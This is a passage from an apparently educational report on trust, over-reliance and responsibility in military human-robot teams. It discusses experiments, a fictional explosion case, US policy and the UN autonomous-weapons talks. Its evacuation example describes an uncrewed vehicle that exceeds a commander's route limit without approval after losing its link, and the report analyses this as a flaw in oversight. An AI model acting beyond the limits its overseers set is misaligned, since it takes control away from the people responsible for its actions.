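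Using a single threshold for every action would also waste useful information. The alert raises the chance that a view contains an object from 2 per cent to 27 per cent. That is ample reason to turn the camera back to the wall or keep the squad under cover for another minute, but it is far too low to justify opening fire.

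## Responding to robot errors and preventing over-reliance

Suppose a robot labels 20 stair landings correctly, then labels one empty when a man is standing on it. One squad leaves the robot outside from then on and sends a soldier up the stairs first, so it may now be relying on the robot too little. Another squad dismisses the error as a fluke and relies on the robot too much, accepting every label without looking at the video. The squads need opposite remedies, because a message that restores the first squad's trust would give the second even less reason to check.

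### Repairing trust after an error

Trust repair is the attempt to restore trust after an error. *Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) lists four verbal methods: an apology expresses regret, a denial rejects the blame, an explanation gives the reason for the error, and a promise commits to better behaviour. It was still largely unknown whether these methods work for robots, so *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI*, also by Esterwood and Robert, brought together the scattered studies on robots.

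*Trust repair in human-agent teams* (Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues, 2021) tested apologies and explanations in a computer game. The 66 participants, mostly students, walked back to base with a virtual robot that a hidden experimenter controlled. The robot first warned correctly of enemies, then reported none just before an armed enemy appeared. Afterwards it told everyone that its advice had been wrong. Some participants heard only this, while others also heard an apology, an explanation that the robot had misclassified the enemy because he carried an ally's weapon, or both.

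On a seven-point scale, average trust fell from 5.06 to 4.01 after the ambush and then recovered to 4.44. The recovery was clearly significant only among participants who heard both the regret and the explanation. But that group had lost more trust than the others before hearing any message, so it had more room to recover, and it still finished with lower trust than the group that heard neither. The messages also did not affect participants' stated willingness to follow the robot's next advice. These results only weakly support Kox and colleagues' claim that regret is crucial.

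In a later experiment, reported in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022), 65 Dutch military personnel and 64 civilians watched videos of a house search in which a drone scouted ahead. On the second floor, the drone wrongly reported that the way was clear, and the searcher encountered a thief or a smoking bomb. Half of the participants then heard the drone explain which sensor had failed and apologize.

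Civilians' trust rose by 0.80 points on a six-point scale after the apology, compared with 0.34 points without one. Among the soldiers, the apology made no significant difference. Some of them said afterwards that "I was wrong" is normal to say in the military but "I am sorry" is not. That could plausibly explain the result, but the apology also contained an explanation, so the experiment can't show which part failed. Nor does it firmly establish that soldiers and civilians differ, because with groups this small an effect can be significant in one and not the other by chance.

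The soldiers' trust still recovered by about 0.7 points on average, perhaps because nothing else went wrong. For a military robot, a plain statement of the fault seems better than an apology, since soldiers can use the information even if it doesn't raise their trust.

#### An error or a choice

An explanation can also damage trust further. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), 44 students followed a virtual partner, either a four-legged robot or a human soldier, through two missions. In each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead. The partner attributed one explosion to an error, saying its sensor had been too weak, and the other to a choice, saying it had taken the quickest route to save time. Participants rated the partner's ability, benevolence (whether it acted in their interest) and integrity from one to five.

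| Explanation and rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After the choice explanation, benevolence ratings fell further, as much for the human partner as for the robot. This reaction seems reasonable. If a robot puts speed ahead of the soldiers' safety without their agreement, a better-worded explanation won't help, and the squad leader needs a way to change the robot's priorities.

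Participants' ratings of the robot's ability rose from 2.4 to 3.0 after an explanation that its sensor was too weak, although nobody had fixed the sensor. Kox (2025), in *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, suggests that admitting the mistake worked like an apology, or that some participants blamed the sensor and not the robot. Kox argues that the aim should be calibrated trust rather than maximum trust. By that standard, part of this recovery was unjustified, because a soldier walking behind the robot would be in as much danger as before.

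#### Promises and demonstrations

A promise that the error won't happen again has the same weakness unless engineers have changed something. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) describes the evidence on promises as inconsistent. It also cites a 2021 study by Guo and Yang in which people's trust grew as they watched a robot complete tasks.

Testing the robot again takes longer than having it apologise, but it gives soldiers evidence about the robot. After the error on the landing, the operator could put someone in the same corner and repeat the search ten times. If the robot finds him only six times, the squad knows to check that kind of corner on the video. Ten successes would be encouraging but still compatible with an error rate of up to about 26 per cent.

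The best moment for an apology or explanation is unclear. Webb and Hunt report that apologies tend to work better soon after the error, while Kox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an apology helped only if it came when people next had to decide whether to trust the robot. A warning about a known fault is most useful at the time of that decision, regardless of its effect on trust. The operator could report the fault immediately and repeat the warning before the next staircase.

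### Keeping trust sufficient for the task

Webb and Hunt argue that repairing trust after an error is too narrow a goal, because the amount of trust a team needs changes with the task. A team needs little trust in a slow robot mapping an empty building, but a lot in an unreliable drone near civilians. They propose "trust satisficing", or keeping trust good enough for the task. When trust is too low, the team can try to raise it, or it can use variable autonomy to give a person more control, so that the task demands less of the robot.

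If a squad no longer believes the robot's labels, the operator could steer the camera and watch the video instead. The robot would still go up the stairs first, but the squad would only need to trust its legs, camera and radio link. This is often a better response than an apology because the squad can keep using the robot without being persuaded to believe the labels again. Steering the camera and watching the video take up the operator's attention, so an operator with four robots may have to stop two of them.

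Lowering the demand is especially useful in newly formed teams. People who have never worked together often have to extend "swift trust", a provisional confidence that lets them start at once. Webb and Hunt cite Haring and colleagues, who trace swift trust in robots to what people have heard or assume beforehand, the robot's appearance, the surroundings and each person's general tendency to trust. A platoon that borrows a robot for one night may know only that it came from a good company and looks well kept, neither of which shows whether its camera works in smoke. Such a team would be wise to start with tasks that need little trust.

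Webb and Hunt suggest standard rules across a military service for when control passes between robots and people. Soldiers who meet an unfamiliar robot would at least know who may override it. They also recommend training people on where the robot may fail, but leave open whether this works best hours, days or weeks before a mission.

#### Measuring, modelling and acting

Webb and Hunt want the system to repeatedly measure trust during the mission, update a model of it and act on the result. They rule out pop-up questions in dangerous missions, so the system would instead record signs of trust such as how often the operator intervenes, how long decisions take, how close people stay to the robot and where they look.

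Each robot would then keep two models, one of how far it can rely on its teammates and one of how far they trust it. Trust is hidden, so the models would estimate it from the recorded signs using Bayesian probability. Suppose a model starts with a 70 per cent probability that the operator trusts the robot enough for its task, and the operator then overrides it. If operators with enough trust override the robot in 20 per cent of such situations, and those without it in 60 per cent, the probability falls to 44 per cent:

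**(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.44**

These numbers are illustrative. For a real robot, researchers would have to measure how often each kind of operator overrides it on each task.

If estimated trust falls too low, the robot might explain itself, or a person might take more control. If trust seems too high, the system could warn of a limitation, a step researchers call trust dampening. After the mission, the team would compare the estimates with interviews and use simulations to check whether other actions would have worked better.

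Webb and Hunt present the full cycle as an outline, but they and their colleagues have studied parts of it. A 2025 study examined using explanations to restore trust. In a 2024 experiment on measuring trust, they tracked 22 people, each working with two wheeled robots in a space of about 200 square metres, and deliberately interrupted communications. Changes in trust correlated with how closely people's movements matched those of the robot they used most. Webb and Hunt think lost trust made coordination harder. But a person may move out of step with a robot because it isn't responding, and 22 people are too few to separate the two explanations.

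The cycle could also do harm if the system misreads caution. An operator may be watching the robot more closely because they have noticed that its camera is dirty, and a robot that then tried to win back trust would work against the operator's good judgement. Until researchers have tested the models, it seems safer to let the system offer manual control or issue warnings, but not try to raise trust.

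### Following a robot that is wrong

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) provides the most alarming evidence of over-reliance. It reports two experiments with 558 people in total. Participants saw a series of eight aerial photographs, each shown for 0.65 seconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed with them half of the time and disagreed half of the time, at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

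| | Students in the laboratory (135) | Adults online (423) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants reversed their decisions about firing about as often when the robot was on a screen as when it was physically in the room. In the online experiment, they changed 67.9 per cent of the answers that a talking humanoid disagreed with, and 65.1 per cent of those that a plain machine disagreed with in a text box. Removing a robot's face and voice would therefore do little to prevent this over-reliance.

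Participants behaved less irrationally than the results suggest. Their main mistake was to assume that the robot was competent. It had told them that it could process such images, although it also said that it could make mistakes, and they never learned which answers were right. If someone is right 72 per cent of the time, believes that the robot is right 80 per cent of the time, and assumes that their errors are independent, they should expect the robot to be right in 61 per cent of their disagreements. They should also expect to disagree with it in about 37 per cent of trials, or between four and five out of 12, so the six disagreements that participants saw would hardly have looked suspicious.

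Soldiers can make the same assumption about a newly issued robot. But the reversal rates don't carry over to trained soldiers. Holbrook and colleagues tested no military personnel, and they acknowledge that remembering a symbol is nothing like identifying a real target. Participants had no rules for opening fire, no second sensor and no way to look again. They took the task seriously, but it was not especially stressful. Real danger could make people either more careful or more dependent on the robot.

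#### The West Point comparison

Wrong advice had much less effect in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or enemy. They then received advice from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Defense One described the AI as a chatbot, but it only offered an identification.

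In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer less than half as often as civilians. Across all these trials, including those with correct advice, the rates were 3.9 per cent for cadets and 9.0 per cent for civilians. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

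The experiment didn't train anyone, and the cadets and civilians differed in more than their military education. The cadets identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly. The civilians identified 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, so they had more reason to take advice. They also came from nine countries and took part in 2022, three years before the cadets. The statistical adjustment reduces some of these differences but can't show that military education caused the result.

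Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that the cadets were no less averse to AI than the civilians. But only about half of the trials contained correct advice, and the 516 trials in the cadets' count match the number of easy trials with AI advice. The count therefore seems to include trials in which a cadet already agreed with the AI and kept the same answer, so it is a poor measure of under-reliance.

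Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they read that the adviser had been tested extensively as when they read that testing was still under way. Advisers with either description were equally likely to be right, so the difference came from the description alone. Relying more on a tested adviser makes sense only if such descriptions are accurate.

#### From a screen to a staircase

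Participants in the easier aircraft trials could check the advice against a picture and a guide to the shapes, whereas in the drone experiments the symbol had already disappeared. This probably explains part of the gap between the two studies, although their rates are not directly comparable because Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements. A squad waiting outside a building is closer to the drone experiments, because it can't see the landing.

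Participants in both studies also formed their own opinion before they heard the advice, whereas a soldier who receives the label "empty" usually has no earlier opinion to compare it with. Because the adviser in the aircraft task made an identification whenever it gave advice, Kahn and colleagues could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alert. These errors may be the most common danger with a scout robot, since a squad that receives no alert may assume that nobody is there.

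The comparison is therefore fair evidence that cadets will stick with an answer they can check, but weak evidence of how a tired platoon would treat a robot's report. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

### Remedies and the time they take

**Training on failures** takes no time during the mission, so it is the easiest remedy to adopt. The evidence for it is indirect. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more over-reliance errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. A squad that has seen only successes is probably also more likely to over-rely on its robot. The half-hour test with recorded robot outputs, suggested earlier for measuring reliance, could double as practice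 if a trainer went through the answers afterwards. It should include examples of each important fault, because a soldier who has learned to doubt the camera in smoke may still accept an old picture when the radio link lags.

**Confidence displays** take only a second or two to read, but their effect is uncertain. In the Dutch experiment, soldiers and civilians both trusted the drone more overall when it gave a percentage for its certainty, and it gave 70 per cent for the advice that turned out to be wrong. Participants couldn't accept or reject the advice, so the experiment doesn't show that the figures reduced over-reliance. A made-up number might have raised trust just as much. The earlier IMPACT experiment provides better evidence on over-reliance, because students who saw what the software was uncertain about rejected more of its wrong plans. For a staircase, a message such as "left corner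 not visible" is likely to be more useful than "70%".

A second check can fail if people change their answers just because the other observer disagrees. In the drone experiments, the robot gave the second opinion, and participants became less accurate because they gave up their own answers without new evidence. When two observers disagree, they should look again, preferably from another angle. The second observer should also answer before hearing the first, to avoid repeating the first observer's mistake. Moving the camera and looking again might take 20 seconds. A squad behind a wall can usually spare that time, but a squad under fire in the street may not be able to.

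**A forced pause** makes people think before they can act on advice. Holbrook and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures of this kind reduced over-reliance on AI, but the task was planning healthy meals. They suggest testing a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing advice only on request. Committing to an answer first isn't enough, since their own participants did that and still changed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. (An experiment on time pressure comes under "How working with machines changes soldiers' moral decisions and sense of responsibility".)

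A pause also has to fit into the mission. In the earlier example of a detector that gives 67 alerts in 33 minutes, a 20-second pause at each alert would take up 22 of those minutes. If the squad pauses only before actions it can't undo, such as opening fire or sending someone through a door, three such actions would require only one minute of pauses. The operator can use each pause to turn the camera back to the corner it missed.

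## Deciding who is responsible when soldiers and robots share a decision

Even a squad that has practised with failures, and that pauses before irreversible actions, will sometimes act on a wrong label. If someone gets hurt, an investigating officer has to work out who made which decision and whether it was reasonable. The invented case below shows why this is difficult when several people and a robot have contributed.

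### A room marked empty

A squad under fire plans to enter a building by blowing a hole in its back wall. It first sends an unarmed four-legged robot through the front door. The robot maps the ground floor and marks the back room "empty". The operator radios "back room clear" to the squad leader, who sets off the charge. The blast injures a woman lying behind an overturned sofa.

The software marks a room empty when the camera has covered at least 80 per cent of the floor and the software has detected nobody. Testers had tried it in 200 rooms. In 180 of them, the room was empty or someone stood in the open, and every label was right. In the other 20, someone lay behind furniture, and the software marked six of those rooms empty. The test report gave both results. The one-page card that reached the company gave only the total, 194 right labels out of 200, or 97 per cent.

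The operator had two robots, one inside a building and one outside. At first, the robot inside stopped at each doorway until the operator had looked at the video. When the robot outside got stuck, the operator switched the one inside to automatic survey. Its radio link then dropped for 40 seconds. When the link came back, the map showed the back room as empty, with a small warning that the left corner was not visible. The squad leader wanted an answer at once.

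| Person | Knew | Decided | Could have prevented the injury by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The label covers only what the camera sees | To display the word "empty" | Displaying "nobody seen, 80% of floor viewed" |
| Tester | The robot missed 6 of 20 hidden people | To put this in the test report | Insisting that the card include it |
| Company commander | The robot was "97% accurate" | To give one operator two robots and let squads use the labels | Asking about the other 3 per cent, or requiring a look at the video before any use of explosives |
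| Operator | Nobody had looked at the room on video | To switch to automatic survey, then report "clear" | Reporting "marked empty, not checked" |
| Squad leader | The operator had reported the room clear | To set off the charge | Asking whether anyone had looked |

Nobody in the table lied or disobeyed an order, but no one knew about both the hidden people and the charge. The tester knew only about the hidden people, and the squad leader knew only about the charge.

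### Where responsibility becomes unclear

Responsibility is unclear partly because the squad leader received a label instead of a picture. If the operator had forwarded a picture and the leader had overlooked the woman's foot in it, the mistake would have been the leader's. But the developer had already made part of the leader's decision months earlier by choosing the 80 per cent threshold for the label, without knowing that anyone would use it to decide about explosives. How far the leader is at fault depends on whether anyone had explained what "empty" meant.

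After the switch to automatic survey, the squad leader still heard "clear" in the same voice, even though no soldier had looked at the room. Whoever changes a robot's level of autonomy therefore has a duty to tell the people who rely on its reports.

During the 40 seconds without a link, the operator had no view from the robot and could not stop it. If it had knocked someone down the stairs then, the operator would have been formally in charge but unable to prevent it. The person who chose what the robot should do without a link (continue, wait or come back) had more influence over its actions during that time.

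Passing the order through the operator also removed information. The squad leader wanted to know whether it was safe to blast through the wall, but the robot received an order to map the ground floor, which it did. A human scout who knew about the charge would probably have looked behind the sofa. The operator didn't know about it, so he or she had no particular reason to treat the back room differently from the kitchen.

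A log would show that the warning was on the operator's screen four seconds before the word "clear". If trained operators need 20 seconds to turn a camera and check a corner, the operator did not have a fair chance to check, even though the log makes this look like negligence. Four seconds was enough time to say "wait", so the operator is responsible for not saying it. Whoever designed the warning to appear only after the label, or taught squads to expect instant answers, is responsible for the shortage of time.

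### The rules in December 2026

#### US policy

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version seems to be in force, since Hepworth and colleagues still cite it in 2026, but a unit should check for later amendments before relying on its wording. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires designs to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every shot. Many autonomous weapons need senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding.

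The directive requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates such weapons to do so with appropriate care and within the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. It does not specify which rank may authorise force. Rules of engagement are a force's own orders on when it may use force and who may decide, so an operator who can fire a robot's turret may lack the authority to do so.

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover the robot in the building, even though the robot's label led directly to the use of explosives. A unit that applies strict procedures only to armed robots will miss cases like this.

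#### The law of armed conflict

People who plan or decide on an attack must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, including checking what they are about to hit. In this case, the duty fell mainly on the squad leader. Asking the operator "Did you look?" would have taken a few seconds and was probably feasible, even under fire.

Command responsibility has a narrower meaning in this body of law than in ordinary military speech. A commander is criminally responsible for subordinates' war crimes if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, although some courts have accepted recklessness. A squad leader who honestly and reasonably believed the room was empty has therefore not committed one, and a robot cannot commit one. Without a subordinate's crime, the company commander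 would not be criminally responsible under this doctrine, however careless the decision to rely on the card.

Military discipline goes further. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler gives the example of a US Navy captain who loses her command after her ship has a negligent collision while she is asleep in her cabin. Filler argues that such leaders lose their posts for failing to build an organisation that acts responsibly without them. This accountability fits the company commander much better than criminal law does.

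The developer is unlikely to be held liable in an American court. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a contractor can avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor knew about. A clear warning to the government about hidden people would therefore protect the developer legally, even if the warning never reached the squad.

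#### The UN talks

Countries discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, an expert group worked from 2024 to 2026 on a draft in five sections, the last on accountability and responsibility. The group's December version, *Rolling Text* (2025), contained the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under this wording, how much control people need and when they exercise it depend on the situation. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair had asked delegates whether people could exercise control indirectly, before a weapon selects its target.

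The chair also moved the phrase from the section on existing law to the rules specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. There it was easier to read as a new commitment than as an existing legal requirement. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch objected to the deletion of a requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using it. That requirement addresses the fault in the worked case most directly, because the company commander could not foresee an error that the card left out.

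The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The report seems to have replaced the earlier phrase with "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the earlier phrase but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the new words set no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control.

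The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. It gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to write an instrument and put off deciding whether it will be binding, as reported in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, and the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers such weapons.

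Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was cut back on the last night. At about two in the morning, it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold criticizes the outcome, but the Swiss president of the conference called it a "significant step forward".

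The conference did not change the rules for a unit preparing a mission, which must still follow existing law, national policy and its own orders. The talks concern weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, so even a binding treaty might not cover an unarmed scout robot.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that with sufficiently independent machines, an investigator could question everyone involved and still find no one to blame. Andreas Matthias made the general argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), about machines that learn. Robert Sparrow applied a version of it to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). Put together, the argument has six steps:

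1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough knowledge of its behaviour and enough control over it.
2. A machine that learns, or that chooses its own actions, can behave in ways that its makers and users could neither predict nor control.
3. Such a machine can therefore cause harm for which no person is fairly responsible.
4. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
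5. Nobody can fairly answer for deaths that such a machine chooses to cause. Its designers could not determine its choices and may have warned about the risk, the commander did not make them, and punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer.
6. It is therefore wrong to use such machines to kill.

Matthias argued for the first three steps and Sparrow for the last three. A reader could accept the gap in step 3 but reject step 4, for example by arguing that it is enough for the state to compensate victims and withdraw the machine.

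Step 2 does not hold in the worked case. The robot learned nothing while it was in the building, and testers had already measured how often it missed people behind furniture. Nobody could have predicted that it would miss this particular woman, but blame doesn't usually require such a specific prediction. A driver who speeds past a school and hits a child is to blame even if he didn't know which child would step out.

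The argument is stronger for a robot that keeps learning after its tests. If it updates its detector every night from the day's video, figures measured on Monday may no longer be accurate by Thursday. But someone still chose to send out a robot whose behaviour nobody could predict, and it seems that person can be held responsible for that choice. Sparrow considers the idea that a commander accepts this risk by using the weapon, but he replies that the more a machine chooses for itself, the less fair it is to hold the commander responsible for its choices. His reply seems right if an army forced the commander to use the robot or hid its record, but it is much less convincing if the commander knew the robot was unpredictable and had an alternative.

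### Whether a chain of decisions settles the blame

Hepworth and colleagues deny that the gap exists, arguing that a hierarchy of human decisions leads up to the deployment of any such system, so "a chain of responsibility is always present". Filler agrees that technology does not create the gap. In his view, any gap results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice, and a commander who delegates the execution of a task remains responsible for it. He argues that it is wrong to use a system in a setting where people can't reliably understand how it will behave, and that those who authorise it anyway are to blame. In some cases, he considers a simple, predictable machine ethically preferable to a more advanced one that nobody understands.

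Filler also applies his standard to commanders who refuse new technology. They are responsible for the avoidable harm if they keep using a slower or less discriminating human method when a well-constrained system could have spared civilians. In the worked case, sending no robot might have meant blasting the wall without any information.

These replies show that there is always someone to question, but not how to share the blame. A different choice by any one of the five people in the table would probably have prevented the injury. The usual test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without a given person's choice, so it identifies all five as causes without determining how much blame each deserves. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in 1980, writing about public officials.

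A person can also be part of the chain without being at fault. The tester found the defect and reported it, as a tester should. The largest share of the fault arguably belongs to the staff member who shortened the test report to a card and left out the six missed people. That person is not in the table, and an investigator who followed the chain of command up from the squad leader might never identify them.

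Records only partly help in deciding who is responsible. Filler distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system produced an output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the result. A robot's log can be better evidence than a frightened soldier's memory. But the log in this case would contain the label, the warning, the switch to automatic survey and the word "clear", and omit the meeting at which someone shortened the test report. The operator is therefore the easiest person to blame, having left the most evidence.

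### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A light on the control panel indicated that the system had sent a valve the command to close. The operators thought it meant the valve had closed, but the valve had stuck open. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had mostly been monitoring suddenly had to fly by hand. In both accidents, the crew's mistakes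 were easier to see than how the design had contributed to them.

Like the valve light, the label "empty" was misread. It described the detector's output, but the squad took it to describe the room. The operator was also handling two robots, received a warning late, and had no say over the card or the threshold. Elish's evidence consists of case studies, which show that blame can fall on the nearest person but not how often this happens.

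Her idea does not clear the operator of blame. The operator knew that no one had checked, and could have said "marked empty, not checked" in about two seconds. The operator therefore had some control and deserves some blame, but it would be unfair to end the inquiry there.

Filler describes the same process from the top of the organisation, where senior leaders can point to how little they knew or controlled. This pushes accountability down to operators and dilutes it above them. He calls it "moral car washing". Not knowing about the six missed people would excuse the company commander only if the commander had no reason to ask, and "97 per cent accurate" was an obvious reason to ask what the other 3 per cent were.

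In the substitution test, safety investigators ask whether other people with the same training would have done the same thing in the same position. A unit could replay the operator's screen to ten other operators, with the same stuck second robot and impatient radio call. If eight of them also report "clear", disciplining one operator will not stop the next from missing a person behind a sofa. If only one does, the operator's own conduct deserves more attention.

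### Meaningful human control or meaningful human command

Armies are choosing between two remedies for cases where the human nearest a robot has too little control over it. Human control means giving that person more control. Human command means accepting that this is often impossible and placing responsibility with whoever set the robot's limits.

#### Control

Meaningful human control requires people to understand a system well enough, and be able to intervene effectively enough, to answer for its use of force. Drawing on earlier reviews, Hepworth and colleagues find four elements common to definitions of the term: operators have training and clear information; they have a way to intervene and enough time to use it; the system is well tested and predictable; and an accountability framework covers the system's whole life, from design to disposal.

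The argument for human control is that it places responsibility on someone who could have acted differently. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomed draft wording that people cannot transfer responsibility to machines, but insisted that accountability means something only if people have meaningful control. In the worked case, a rule requiring the operator to look at every room would have met this standard, and the operator might well have found the woman.

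Hepworth and colleagues object that such control depends on a radio link that an enemy will try to jam, and on human reactions that may be too slow. Requiring an operator to be able to intervene at every moment also removes much of the benefit of an autonomous robot. The most damaging version of this objection is that such control can be unfair to the operator. An army can create a moral crumple zone by putting a person in front of a screen, calling that control, and holding the person responsible for things he or she had no practical chance to stop.

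#### Command

Hepworth and colleagues instead propose meaningful human command, which applies mission command to machines by letting the robot make its own choices within the commander's intent and limits. S. Kate Devitt had introduced the term in 2023 with a different emphasis, proposing that commanders write instructions in advance for what a system may do in foreseeable situations, much as patients do for their future medical care.

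The 2026 chapter illustrates the proposal with a fictional casualty evacuation. Aircraft cannot reach a badly wounded soldier, so the commander sends him to hospital in an uncrewed vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks a partly covered one. The vehicle is to put concealment ahead of speed, and to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle cannot get its message through, so it takes the detour without approval. The report arrives when the vehicle is partway along the detour, and the commander approves.

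Commanders already know this model, and it still works when the link fails. It also leaves the main decision to someone who has time to think about it. Filler likewise holds that commanders exercise control when they design, authorise and constrain a system, as well as at the moment of execution.

The evacuation also shows the weak point, because the vehicle gained freedom just when nobody could supervise it, and it went beyond a limit the commander had set. The soldier in the story survives, but if the soldier had died on the detour, the commander could have said that the vehicle exceeded its orders, and the developer could have said that it followed the commander's intent.

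Mission command can deal with responsibility among people because a subordinate who departs from an order can explain why and face discipline. A subordinate can also refuse an unlawful order. A machine offers none of these safeguards, so a person has to take on the subordinate's share of the responsibility. Hepworth and colleagues want to make the whole unit accountable through team controls and doctrine. That could reduce the pressure on the individual operator, but the unit could also accept blame without anyone in it changing anything.

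The two models overlap. A commander can fairly be held responsible for a robot's choices only if the robot's limits are clear and testers have shown how it behaves within them. Meaningful control also requires both conditions. If people may exercise control before a weapon acts, as the UN chair allowed in a question, a well-written order is a form of control.

Command and control still lead to different instructions for when the link fails, and it seems sensible to choose between them task by task. Command suits a task such as choosing a route, where the robot can usually turn back and a wrong choice mostly wastes time. Control suits any label that a soldier will use to decide whether to use force or send people through a door. The evacuation is a harder case, because waiting for permission could have killed the casualty. The commander should have stated in the order what the vehicle was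 to do without a link.

### A responsibility table for the mission

A unit can settle most of these points in a few minutes before it leaves. The table below assigns duties based on the worked case. It is a proposal that no study has tested, and it cannot remove anyone's legal obligations.

| Question | Who | What they agree beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the task? | The squad leader, through the operator | The leader states what the squad will do with the answer, and the operator repeats it back |
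| Who changes the level of autonomy? | The operator, within limits from the company commander | The operator announces each change to the squad leader |
| Who verifies a label? | The operator, from the video | "Seen empty" means that a person has looked; "marked empty" means that only software has. No one uses explosives on "marked empty" |
| Who stops the robot? | The operator, or any soldier beside it who sees danger | Where the emergency stop is, and that nobody needs permission to use it |
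| Who answers if the link fails? | The company commander for the robot's preset behaviour; the operator for reporting the loss | Whether the robot waits, returns or continues, and for how long. Labels made during the loss count as unchecked |

The unit should then check that each person named has the information, time and equipment to do the job. One operator with two moving robots can't watch every room on video. The company commander could assign a second operator, have one robot wait while the other searches, or accept that some rooms will only be "marked empty" and tell the squad leader to find another way through the wall.

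## How working with machines changes soldiers' moral decisions and sense of responsibility

Naming the squad leader in a responsibility table as the person who decides whether to use explosives doesn't ensure that the leader will think the decision through. The leader may adopt a machine's recommendation without weighing the danger to whoever is inside, or may weigh the danger and still feel that the machine made part of the choice. The Australian Army Research Centre describes the worry that soldiers who can blame a machine will take less care to prevent mistakes. It also describes the danger of "moral deskilling", in which soldiers who leave hard ethical decisions to software gradually lose the ability to make them.

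Experiments have examined whether a machine's advice changes soldiers' decisions or their sense of responsibility. None of the experiments described here tested for moral deskilling, which would probably take years to appear.

### Measuring the sense of agency

The sense of agency is a person's experience of controlling their own actions and, through them, events in the outside world. The simplest way to study it is to ask people about it. In the Belgian experiments described below, soldiers rated their responsibility for a decision from −100 (none) to 100 (full). But officer training teaches cadets to take responsibility, so they may give the answer they think is expected.

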